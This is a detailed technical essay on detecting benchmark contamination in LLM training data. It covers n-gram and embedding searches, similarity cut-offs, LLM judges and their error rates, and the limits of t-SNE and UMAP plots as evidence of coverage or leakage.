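Developers sometimes cite a low n-gram score as evidence that their gains are genuine. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, present 9,225 synthetic problems that GPT-5 wrote from a list of scientific topics. They compared them with GPQA Diamond and with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. For each training question they took the highest Jaccard similarity to any test question, and then averaged:

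Scoreₙ = (1/|T|) × Σ (over t in T) max (over s in S) J(Gₙ(t), Gₙ(s))

Here T is the set of training questions, S is the set of test questions, and Gₙ(t) is the set of n-grams in question t. The score for GPQA Diamond was 0 with both 8-grams and 13-grams. The score for Humanity's Last Exam was 0.00000789 with 8-grams and 0 with 13-grams.

One exact copy among the training questions would have raised the score to at least 1/9,225, or about 0.00011, fourteen times the highest figure reported. The check therefore rules out any verbatim copy of a question from either test, but it provides almost no evidence about rewordings. If the dataset contained a version of every GPQA Diamond question, each altered as much as the ducks question, the score could still be 0. Averaging also makes the measure less sensitive as a dataset grows. For example, 100 exact copies among ten million examples would give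 a score of 0.00001, about the same as the value for Humanity's Last Exam.

Zhu and colleagues checked only two of the tests on which they report results. The student's largest gain was on a test they did not check, the November 2025 round of the mathematics competition HMMT. Its score rose by 9.7 points there, compared with 4.3 on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 on Humanity's Last Exam. For HMMT, the dates are better evidence against overlap than the n-gram search, because the version of GPT-5 that wrote the problems is from August 2025 and could not have learned questions first set that November.

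### Nearest neighbours by embedding

An embedding search can find the reworded ducks question, but its results depend on several choices.

A search should embed test items in a form that matches the training data. Code repositories often contain the solution to an exercise without the question, whereas in fine-tuning data the solution follows the question. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore embedded MBPP's questions and solutions separately when they searched pretraining data, and joined them when they searched fine-tuning data. Comparing only the questions could easily have missed one of the duplicates they print, a bare C function for the volume of a sphere.

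An embedding condenses a whole text into one list of numbers, so a short exercise in the middle of a long tutorial has little influence on it. Splitting documents into chunks helps, but very short chunks separate questions from their answers and increase the number of comparisons. Spiesberger and colleagues kept chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens. A one-line exercise with a one-line solution may fall below the 50-token minimum.

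Embedding models also differ in what they recognize. Yang and colleagues tested two small models, one mainly English and one multilingual, on a mixture of 100 duplicate pairs and 100 random pairs. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

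On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, the English model scored 0.985 for English rewordings and 0.179 for Chinese translations, while the multilingual model scored about 0.94 for both. These results did not predict how the multilingual model would do on US history questions, where it scored 0.985 for the translations but only 0.111 for the English rewordings. With 100 duplicates in the mixture, a score that low means the model caught at most a dozen of them.

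Measuring overlap as a share of the training data can give a very different figure from measuring it as a share of the test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, gives both. The developers compared their fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data. Those examples matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of all the questions, spread over 22 of the benchmarks. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon*, from an 8-gram search against 208 benchmarks, is 0.026% of training documents. Because this is a share of the training data, it does not show how much of any test leaked, and the developers note that their search cannot find paraphrases or translations. The *Tulu 3* developers counted test items instead and treated a training set as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the items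 in any test.

A search that starts from the test items can also miss duplicates if it checks too few neighbours of each item. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, the nearest neighbour was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems, but about 76% had a duplicate among the nearest 100. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks in CodeAlpaca by examining only the nearest neighbour of each task, so the true number may well be higher. The number of neighbours checked matters even more to a developer who wants to delete duplicates. If a test item has 300 duplicates, a search that stops at the nearest 100 neighbours leaves at least 200 in the data.

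### Why a similarity cut-off does not transfer

Many embedding searches count a pair as a match when its similarity is above a cut-off. Published cut-offs range from 0.35 to 0.9, partly because they serve different purposes. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* treats two texts as unrelated if their similarity is below 0.35. In *Optimsyn* (2026), which describes a method for generating synthetic data, the developers delete an example if its similarity is above 0.85.

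Other thresholds are harder to justify. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, deletes a training claim if its similarity to another training claim is at least 0.70, but deletes it for resembling a test claim only if the similarity is at least 0.90. A training claim with a similarity of 0.85 to a test claim can therefore stay, although the same similarity to another training claim would have removed it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cybersecurity model, keeps candidate matches with similarities between 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching already catches anything closer. But a light rewording could score above 0.95 without sharing a long run of words with the test item, and both checks would then miss it.

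Even for a single purpose, the right cut-off depends on the embedding model and the subject of the questions. Embedding models differ in how close together they place unrelated texts. For the same HumanEval pairs, Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.6 with one model and 0.9 with another. They also found that abstract algebra questions in MMLU resemble one another far more than sociology questions do. A cut-off of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions, while one of 0.8 would suit algebra but miss reworded sociology questions.

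The size of the training set also matters, because a test item's nearest-neighbour score is the highest of its similarities to all the training examples. Suppose one unrelated text in a million scores above 0.6 against a given test item. A search of 10,000 examples then has about a 1% chance of finding such a text, while a search of 100 million will find about 100. A cut-off that gave almost no false alarms on a small fine-tuning set could therefore flag every test item when applied to a web-scale corpus.

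Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how quickly neighbours get closer. They embedded about 190 million documents from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages, drew random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each document's nearest neighbour within its subset. If embeddings were evenly distributed over a sphere in d dimensions, the average gap between the nearest neighbour's similarity and 1 would shrink with the number of documents N according to

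1 − M ∝ N^(−2/d)

where M is the similarity to the nearest neighbour. If texts effectively varied in 20 dimensions, for example, a corpus 100 times larger would have a gap 37% smaller, and a typical nearest neighbour would move from 0.60 to about 0.75.

The measurements followed a power law of this kind up to about a million documents. Beyond ten million, the gap shrank faster than the law predicts. In a fully synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the measurements departed from the law at a size ten times smaller, which Kazdan and colleagues attribute to lower diversity. They measured distances within a corpus rather than between a corpus and a test, but the reasoning about maxima applies to both. A developer who generates ten times as much data by the same method should expect closer matches to the test even if nothing has leaked, though some of those matches will be real duplicates.

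A developer can calibrate a cut-off, rather than borrow one, by having a sample of pairs judged at each level of similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for programming problems, using pairs from the most similar 0.1%. Fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates below a similarity of about 0.35. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. They suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical cut-off. With their embedding model, deleting everything above 0.8 would remove many examples that aren't duplicates and still leave duplicates behind. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* uses the same embedding model and bases its 0.35 cut-off partly on this work, but applying that cut-off to GSM8K was an extrapolation, because GSM8K's questions are of a different kind.

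### Judging the candidates

The *Tulu 3* developers tried embeddings but went back to n-gram matching because they found it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts that were merely of the same kind. A language-model judge is meant to make that distinction. Yang and colleagues' version, the LLM decontaminator, retrieves the k training examples with the highest cosine similarity to each test item. It then prompts a strong language model (they used GPT-4) to judge, one example at a time, whether the example is a rewording of the test item. It outputs the pairs that the model labels as rewordings. If there are only a few hundred candidates, a person can review them instead.

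The LLM decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.995 on reworded and translated items from MMLU and HumanEval. This test was easy because the non-duplicates were random pairs, whereas in a real search the decontaminator has to judge the pairs most easily mistaken for duplicates. It found rewordings of 31 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in a small sample of The Stack, a collection of public code. In MathInstruct, a fine-tuning dataset, it found rewordings of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems.

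Other researchers have added further signals. The developers of phi-1, a small programming model, combined embeddings with a comparison of code structure. Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, proposes a detector with four levels:

- the probabilities that the trained model assigns to the least likely words of a test item
- embedding similarity, combined with a check for training examples that cluster around test items
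- similarity between written chains of reasoning
- the drop in accuracy when the test questions are reworded

The probability and accuracy checks need the trained model as well as the data. Mehta compared the detector with simpler methods on 450 benchmark items, using training data built for the comparison. The table gives F1 scores.

| What the training data contain | 13-gram | Embedding | LLM decontaminator | Four levels |
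|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.925 | 0.520 | 0.780 | 0.960 |
| Rewordings | 0.400 | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.875 |
| Problems of the same type | 0.165 | 0.490 | 0.550 | 0.755 |
| Similar chains of reasoning | 0.210 | – | – | 0.650 |

The cut-off probably explains the low embedding score for exact copies. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so the search should have caught them all. If so, about two in three of its flags were false. Mehta emphasizes the third row, but its problems are benchmark-adjacent data, not leakage, so a judge looking for rewordings is right not to flag them. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because a breakdown by benchmark gives the best rival a score of 0.490, compared with 0.550 for the LLM decontaminator.

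Which pairs the judge flags depends on its instructions. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of filters for reinforcement-learning data, uses four labels: SAME, SUBSUMES, VARIANT and DIFFERENT. Its filter removes pairs labelled SAME or SUBSUMES. The puzzles about Emil and Diane are semantic duplicates, but they would presumably be labelled VARIANT and kept.

### What a second pass buys

Spiesberger and colleagues, unusually, report how often their judge was wrong. They labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with those of the judge, a fast Gemini model. The judge correctly flagged at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It missed more pairs when the test item was only a special case or a component of the training example: 30.4% of them for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

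Even with an error rate of 5.5%, many of the judge's flags can be false, because most candidates are not duplicates. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are real duplicates and that the judge misses a fifth of them. It flags 80 real duplicates and about 50 of the 900 other pairs, so nearly four flags in ten are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 were real duplicates, it would flag 8 of them and about 54 other pairs. Judging only the most similar pairs, where duplicates are common, reduces the share of false flags.

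A second judge that reads only the flagged pairs can remove most of the false ones. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the numbers in the first example become:

| | Real duplicates | Other pairs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | – |
| Flagged by the first judge | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Flagged by both judges | 64 | 3 | 96% |

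With two passes, 36 real duplicates go unflagged instead of 20, because the second judge checks only the pairs that the first one flagged. Two passes therefore suit an estimate of how common duplicates are. A developer who is cleaning a training set may prefer a single pass, because deleting 50 harmless examples loses little training data.

The improvement is smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues' two judges may do so, because both were Gemini models and the second, stronger one was shown the first one's reasoning, with a warning that it might be wrong. The second judge was also asked whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem. This is a looser standard than their definition of a duplicate, which requires the training problem to be enough to solve the test problem.

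### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied these methods to about 260 gigabytes of text, comprising a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Embedding the text took about two days on eight H100 processors. For each test item and each of five datasets, they judged either the 100 nearest neighbours or 100 random picks from the most similar 0.1%.

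Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate among its nearest neighbours, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and the search stops at 100 neighbours per dataset. They also searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

False positives, by contrast, can greatly inflate a statistic that counts items with *at least one* duplicate. If a judge wrongly flags 5.5% of non-duplicates, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate still has a 99.7% chance of at least one flag. A figure near 100% after a single pass would therefore be very little evidence of real duplicates.

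The MBPP result holds despite this objection, because the single nearest neighbour was already a duplicate for 90% of the tasks, and a 5.5% error rate could explain only a few of those. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues checked up to 500 candidates for each problem and confirmed 1,150 pairs, about two and a half per problem. If the two passes together wrongly accepted one non-duplicate in 200, errors alone would produce about that many. In the hand-labelled sample, the first judge flagged none of the CodeForces pairs that were unrelated or merely shared a technique, but 23 pairs of each kind are too few to rule out an error rate of one in 200. However, a quarter of the confirmed pairs were restatements or paraphrases, which are hard to mistake. The true share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate could be well below three quarters, or above it if a deeper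 search found more.

Judging hundreds of candidates for every test item is expensive, so Spiesberger and colleagues also trained smaller open models to reproduce the judge's labels, using about 13,000 judged pairs for each benchmark. On 560 new MBPP pairs, the smaller model found 125 of 140 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 others. Because the labels came from the judge, these figures measure agreement with it, and the smaller model will have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

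## Drawing a t-SNE or UMAP plot of training data and test items

A duplicate search produces a list of pairs that someone has to read, while a projection shows every text as a dot in one picture, so a reader can compare two whole datasets at a glance. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) consider this immediacy one of the two main virtues of such plots, but they add that a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome. Where a dot lands depends on how the method turns distances between embeddings into positions, and on settings that the person making the plot chooses.

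### t-SNE

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the older of the two usual methods. For each text i, t-SNE centres a Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) on its embedding and gives every other text a weight that falls with distance. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ (over k ≠ i) exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of texts i and j, and σᵢ is the width of the curve. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity.

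Suppose the plot contains the question about Janet's ducks and only three other texts:

| Text | Cosine similarity | Distance | Weight (σ = 0.4) | Probability (σ = 0.4) | Probability (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rewording of the ducks question | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Problem about a cyclist | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Paragraph on egg prices | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

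With the narrow curve, the rewording takes most of the probability. With the wide one, the three texts share it more evenly. Perplexity expresses this as an effective number of neighbours:

Perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

The perplexity is 1.7 for the narrow curve and 2.8 for the wide one, and it would be 3 if all three texts were equally probable. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole plot, typically between 5 and 50, and the program finds the σᵢ that gives each text that perplexity. The curves are therefore narrower for texts in crowded regions than for isolated texts.

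The probabilities don't show how close the neighbours are in absolute terms. If all three similarities were 0.25 lower (0.67, 0.43 and 0.03), every weight would shrink by the same factor and the probabilities would stay the same. So a test item with a reworded copy in the training data can look the same as one whose nearest text is only loosely similar. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove theorems about misleading plots.

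The two probabilities for a pair usually differ, because each text has its own σ. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of texts n, so that the values for all ordered pairs add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Next, t-SNE needs matching probabilities for the dots in the plane. A Gaussian works badly here because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Dots for moderately different texts end up crushed together in the middle. van der Maaten and Hinton therefore used a curve with heavier tails, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

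qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (over k ≠ l) (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where yᵢ is the position of dot i. Before normalization, two dots 2.1 units apart would have a weight of 0.01 under the Gaussian exp(−‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). Under the heavy-tailed curve they have to be about 10 units apart to get the same weight, which opens gaps between groups.

The program then moves the dots to make the two sets of probabilities agree. It minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

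C = Σ (over i ≠ j) pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss puts a high price on drawing close neighbours far apart and a low price on drawing unrelated texts close together. The method of minimization is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each dot a small step against the slope of the loss:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σ (over j) (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Two dots attract each other if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel each other if it is smaller. van der Maaten and Hinton started from random positions near the centre and took 1,000 steps. For the first 50 they multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4, which makes groups contract and leaves them space to move past one another. The loss has many local minima, so different starting positions can give a different plot.

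### UMAP and its true loss

UMAP starts by linking each text to its k nearest neighbours. According to the paper that introduced it, *UMAP* (2018), the link from text i to neighbour j has the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and the program chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With k = 3, the three texts around the ducks question get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The nearest neighbour always gets 1, however far away it is. UMAP then merges the two directions into one link, with the weight vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) × v(i|j).

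To arrange the dots, UMAP picks links in proportion to their weights and pulls the two ends together. Each time, it also pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen dots, five by default. In principle this minimizes a loss that compares vᵢⱼ with a similarity in the plane, wᵢⱼ:

C = Σ (over i ≠ j) [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ). With a = b = 1, this is the heavy-tailed weight from t-SNE.

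In practice UMAP minimizes something else. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the random sampling does on average. The published loss multiplies the repulsion between two dots by 1 − vᵢⱼ, which is close to 1 for almost every pair. The sampling replaces this factor with (sᵢ + sⱼ)m / 2n, where sᵢ is the sum of the link weights at text i and m is the number of dots pushed away each time. In a dataset of worm cells, the intended factor averaged 0.9999 and the actual one never exceeded 0.0043. The similarity that UMAP aims for in the plane is therefore

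w*ᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ / (vᵢⱼ + (sᵢ + sⱼ)m / 2n)

For a plot of 10,200 texts with k = 15, the added term is about 0.002. A link with a weight of 1 then has a target of 0.998, and a link with a weight of 0.17 has a target of 0.989. The targets are so similar that they record almost nothing beyond which texts are among each other's nearest 15. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by reversing the weights, so that the most distant of the k neighbours counted most. The plot of the worm cells looked much the same, if anything a little better. The distance between two dots in a UMAP cluster is therefore a poor guide to whether one text rewords the other.

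Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) report in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* that replacing the graded weights with a yes-or-no neighbour graph hardly changes t-SNE plots either. They attribute the visible difference between the methods to the loss. UMAP has weaker repulsion relative to its attraction, as *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) had already argued, so it draws tighter clusters with cleaner gaps. Two datasets may look more sharply separated under UMAP for this reason alone.

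Unlike t-SNE and UMAP, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and plots each text's position along the two. The axes have a definite meaning, and the same formula can place a new text on the plot. But two directions out of hundreds capture very little of the variation. In de Bodt and colleagues' plot of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, they accounted for 6.6% of the variance, and topics that were recognizable in the t-SNE and UMAP plots were hard to make out.

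### Preparing the texts and running the projection

Both datasets need the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models have no common scale or axes. They also need the same text format, as in a nearest-neighbour search, or the dots may separate just because only one dataset includes worked solutions. System prompts, answer tags and other boilerplate should be removed before embedding, and any limit on text length should apply to both datasets.

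The two datasets then need to go through t-SNE or UMAP in the same run. In their standard form, neither method learns a rule for placing new texts, and a layout can come out rotated or mirrored without any change in the loss, so coordinates from separate runs can't be compared. Two copies of the same dataset could fail to line up, while two unrelated datasets would appear to overlap because each would spread over roughly the same part of the plane. Some software can add new texts to a finished layout, but it positions them by their nearest neighbours among the texts already in it, so a test item unlike anything in the training data may still land among the training dots.

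Sample sizes affect how mixed the datasets look. Suppose the training examples are so similar to 200 test items that they could have come from the same source. With 10,000 training examples in the plot, a test item's 15 nearest neighbours include 0.3 other test items on average. With 200 training examples, they include about 7.5. The second plot makes it easier to see whether the datasets spread over the same regions. However, cutting 10,000 training examples to a random 200 also removes 98% of any duplicates, so the second plot can't replace a search for them. Both plots are worth making, with the sample sizes given for each. Adding each test item's nearest neighbours from the full training set would bring the duplicates back, but it would also make any training set look close to the test, so the caption would have to mention it.

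*UMAP* warns that the method's approximations can give poor layouts below about 500 points, so a plot of 200 test items and 200 training examples may be too small.

The large-scale arrangement of a plot depends more on the starting positions of the points than on the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) responded to claims that UMAP preserves this arrangement better, which came from a comparison that started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from an informative layout. They found that the two methods did equally badly when both started at random and equally well when both had an informative start. A PCA layout is a sensible start for t-SNE and is part of the protocol in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019). UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from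 its neighbour graph.

Fixing the random seed makes the plot reproducible, and repeating the run with other seeds shows which features depend on the seed. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a structureless three-dimensional cloud, the runs agreed almost perfectly, but all of them showed dense and sparse patches that were only noise. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is real. Drawing a new random sample of the training data for each run is a better test, and it takes almost no extra work when the training set is much larger than the number of points plotted.

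The check also needs plots at several perplexities for t-SNE, or several values of k, the number of neighbours, for UMAP. Low values show small groups more clearly, while high values show the broader arrangement, as openTSNE's *Preserving global structure* explains. Suppose a training sample contains 100 variants of each of 100 seed questions. With k = 15, most variants link only to variants of the same seed, and the data may split into 100 islands. With k = 150, each variant also links to variants of other seeds, and the islands start to join. Neither plot is wrong, but a reader who saw only the first might think that the data covered very little. For 10,000 training examples and 200 test items, perplexities of 5, 30 and 50 would be a reasonable minimum, and UMAP plots might use 5, 15 and 50 neighbours.

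It is best to keep the seed and starting positions fixed when varying the perplexity. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LambdaLens* that perplexity changes the neighbour probabilities before the optimization begins, so a cluster that splits may reflect different neighbourhoods or just a different run. In their experiments with a relative of t-SNE for graphs, random starts alone produced differences of roughly 17–27% between layouts.

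### How 10,000 dots hide 200

Plotting programs draw one dataset after another, and later dots cover earlier ones. Suppose a layout fills 100 square centimetres and every dot is 2 millimetres across. The 10,000 training dots have a combined area of 314 square centimetres, enough to cover the layout three times over. If they are scattered at random, a share e^(−3.14) of the layout, or about 4%, stays uncovered. When the program draws the benchmark first, the centres of only about nine of its 200 dots remain visible. The same calculation for other ways of drawing the plot gives:

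| Drawing | Test dots whose centre no training dot covers |
|---|---|
| Training dots on top, 2 mm across | 9 of 200 |
| All dots in random order, 2 mm across | 61 of 200 |
| Training dots on top, 0.5 mm across | 164 of 200 |
| Test dots on top | 200 of 200 |

The nine visible test dots are also unrepresentative, since they lie where there are no training dots. A reader who sees only these might conclude that the datasets hardly overlap, but the hidden test items are the ones that matter for the check.

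de Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing larger groups first, or putting the dots in random order, and making them smaller and more transparent. At 10% opacity, three training dots on top of a test dot still let 73% of its colour through. Drawing the test items last has the opposite drawback, because large test dots can hide the training examples beneath them and make a region look emptier than it is. The safest arrangement is probably a row of panels with identical coordinates, one for each dataset and one for all of them together. Each panel should have the same scale on both axes and no tick marks, since the numbers on the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning.

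### Two reference sets

Even a carefully drawn plot of only the training data and the benchmark lacks a baseline. If GSM8K's dots lie among those of a synthetic arithmetic dataset, the cause could be leakage or merely coverage. Adding two more sets of texts, each about as large as the benchmark sample, helps to narrow down the cause. These sets have to be included from the start, because adding texts later changes the layout. Bergam and colleagues even found datasets in which adding a single point destroyed the visible clusters. With 200 texts from each source, the balanced plot has 800 points, which is above the sizes for which *UMAP* advises caution.

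One reference set should contain fresh problems of the same type as the benchmark, such as grade-school word problems that people wrote after the training data were complete. These problems cannot have been copied into the training data, so their position shows how close a problem gets to the training examples because of its type alone. If they mix with the training examples as thoroughly as the GSM8K items do, the closeness of GSM8K is unremarkable. If GSM8K items sit inside tight clumps of training examples and the fresh problems do not, the training examples in those clumps are worth reading.

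The other reference set should have the same format but an unrelated subject, such as history questions with worked answers, to show whether the plot separates texts by content. If the history questions are scattered among the arithmetic problems, the embeddings may mainly reflect the shared question-and-answer layout, and the closeness of GSM8K to the training data is very weak evidence of overlap. If the history questions form a separate cluster, the plot can at least distinguish subjects. The width of the gap around that cluster does not measure how different history is from arithmetic, because neither t-SNE nor UMAP preserves distances between clusters.

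The fresh set is harder to get right. Its problems should match the benchmark in length, difficulty and style, or they may lie apart from it for reasons unrelated to leakage. This might happen if LBPP served as the fresh set for HumanEval, because LBPP's problems are harder. Factory-GSM's problems are too similar to the benchmark. They reuse the solution structure of GSM8K questions, so they are semantic duplicates and cannot show where independent problems would fall.

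## What such a plot can show about coverage and leakage

Several papers on synthetic data use a t-SNE plot as evidence that the data are diverse or suit a particular task. Few of these plots were made to check for leakage, but plots made for that purpose look similar and are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### Published plots and their readings

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama 3 model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued by writing a user's question. They compared these questions with those in three older synthetic datasets, Alpaca, Evol Instruct and UltraChat. In the t-SNE plot, the area covered by Magpie's questions "encompasses" that of the other three, which they take as a sign of a broader range of topics.

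If all four datasets went through t-SNE together, the plot supports the modest conclusion that the older datasets have no large region to themselves. The area of a cloud is poor evidence of breadth, because t-SNE measures similarity with narrower curves in crowded regions and so spreads crowded texts out. *t-viSNE* (2020), which describes a tool for inspecting such plots, gives an example of three five-dimensional clusters of different widths that t-SNE draws at roughly the same size. The area a dataset covers also depends heavily on how many of its texts are in the plot, so ten thousand variations on a few themes could fill as much of the page as ten thousand unrelated questions.

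Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, included a benchmark in their plot. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of decisions, such as how much a warehouse should produce each month when demand is uncertain. They generated 113,000 synthetic problems from 91 seed problems and tested the trained model on the benchmark, a set of 132 textbook problems. In the plot, the cloud of synthetic problems covers both the seeds and the benchmark, and they read this as evidence that the synthetic problems are relevant.

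That reading is fair, since problems that had drifted into another subject would probably lie elsewhere. But there are about 850 synthetic problems for every benchmark problem, and the seeds also came from textbooks. Variants of a textbook seed will surround similar benchmark problems whether or not any variant poses the same problem. If somebody hid 132 reworded test items among the 113,000 synthetic problems, the cloud would still surround the benchmark.

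*AIDE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) draws the same conclusion from two opposite plots. Li and colleagues expanded ten seeds per task into about 3,000 examples. For two BIG-Bench tasks, they plotted 600 synthetic examples together with the test items. On a task about cause and effect, the synthetic examples covered all 153 test items. On a task about describing lines of code, the synthetic examples and the 60 test items were "largely disjoint". Li and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data systematically cover the task space, and their caption describes the test data of both tasks as covered. If both overlap and separation count as coverage, no plot could show that coverage was lacking.

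The scores don't show which reading is right. Training on the synthetic data raised Mistral-7B's score from 47.7% to 99.2% on cause and effect and from 46.7% to 91.7% on code, so the model gained 45 points on code even though the clouds there were apart. The code clouds may have separated because of style, since the generating prompts asked for rewritten questions with added constraints. The near-perfect score on cause and effect makes it important to know whether the training data contain reworded test items, but the plot cannot show this.

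Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, measured distances in a t-SNE plot to compare two ways of choosing the best 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for the WizardLM test set. The average distance to the test set was 85.85 for the examples chosen by an older method, IFD, and 67.13 for those chosen by ProDS. They conclude that the ProDS selection matches the test set more closely. This may well be true, because ProDS uses a sample of the test instructions to make its selection and IFD does not. The two averages add little evidence for it, because t-SNE does not preserve long distances.

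An average distance would be a questionable measure even on an accurate map. The reported values are probably averages over all pairs of training and test dots, since nearest-neighbour distances would be much smaller in such a dense plot. Suppose the test items form four equal groups at the corners of a square 20 units wide. Training data that copy the test exactly have an average distance of (0 + 20 + 20 + 28.3)/4, or 17.1. Training data bunched in the middle of the square, close to none of the test items, have an average of 14.1, so they look like a better match. Guo and colleagues' own results also call for caution, because at the 5% level, where they measured the distances, models trained on the IFD selection did slightly better on average across five test sets, including WizardLM.

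Measuring coverage by counting occupied cells avoids relying on long distances, but the count still depends on area. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) projected two million instructions with t-SNE, divided the plane into a grid of 500 by 500 cells and counted the cells containing more than one instruction. They trained models on 36 subsets of 20,000 instructions. Coverage, together with a measure of how much each instruction could teach the model, explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out instructions.

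However, the held-out instructions were a random fifth of the same pool, and Wu and colleagues made the low-coverage subsets by leaving out whole regions of the plane. Models trained on part of a pool should do worse on a sample of all of it, so grouping the instructions by topic label might have predicted the loss just as well. The result supports using the plane to spread a selection over one pool, but it does not show that a high cell count means good coverage of an outside benchmark, because the count does not include the benchmark's items. The rule, taken literally, also gives no credit to a cell with a single instruction, so 20,000 instructions in 20,000 different cells would score zero, though the paper may mean "at least one". Wu and colleagues also list distortion by t-SNE as a possible source of error.

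### The same picture with and without leakage

Whether two clouds mix and whether the training data contain duplicates of test items are separate facts, and all four combinations can occur:

| | Training data contain duplicates | Training data contain no duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| **Clouds mix** | Reworded test items among thousands of ordinary problems of the same type | Independently written problems of the same type |
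| **Clouds are separate** | Test items translated or rewritten as code | Data on another subject |

Suppose a benchmark has 500 arithmetic problems and a developer has 10,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic set includes one reworded copy of each of 200 test problems. These copies are 2% of the training data, but they affect 40% of the test. If the model would solve 60% of both the leaked and unleaked problems without the copies, but solves 95% of the leaked ones after training on them, its score rises from 60% to 74%.

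The plot would look like ordinary coverage. If the 10,000 training dots were scattered at random over 100 square centimetres, a test dot placed anywhere among them would be, on average, half a millimetre from the nearest one. A leaked item that t-SNE drew right on top of its reworded copy would therefore be only half a millimetre closer to a training dot than average, which is about the width of a small dot. Removing the 200 copies would change the average gap by 1%, and nobody could tell the plots with and without them apart by eye.

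The fresh problems recommended as a reference set would not help much in this case, because they would appear as close to the training dots on the plot as the leaked items do.

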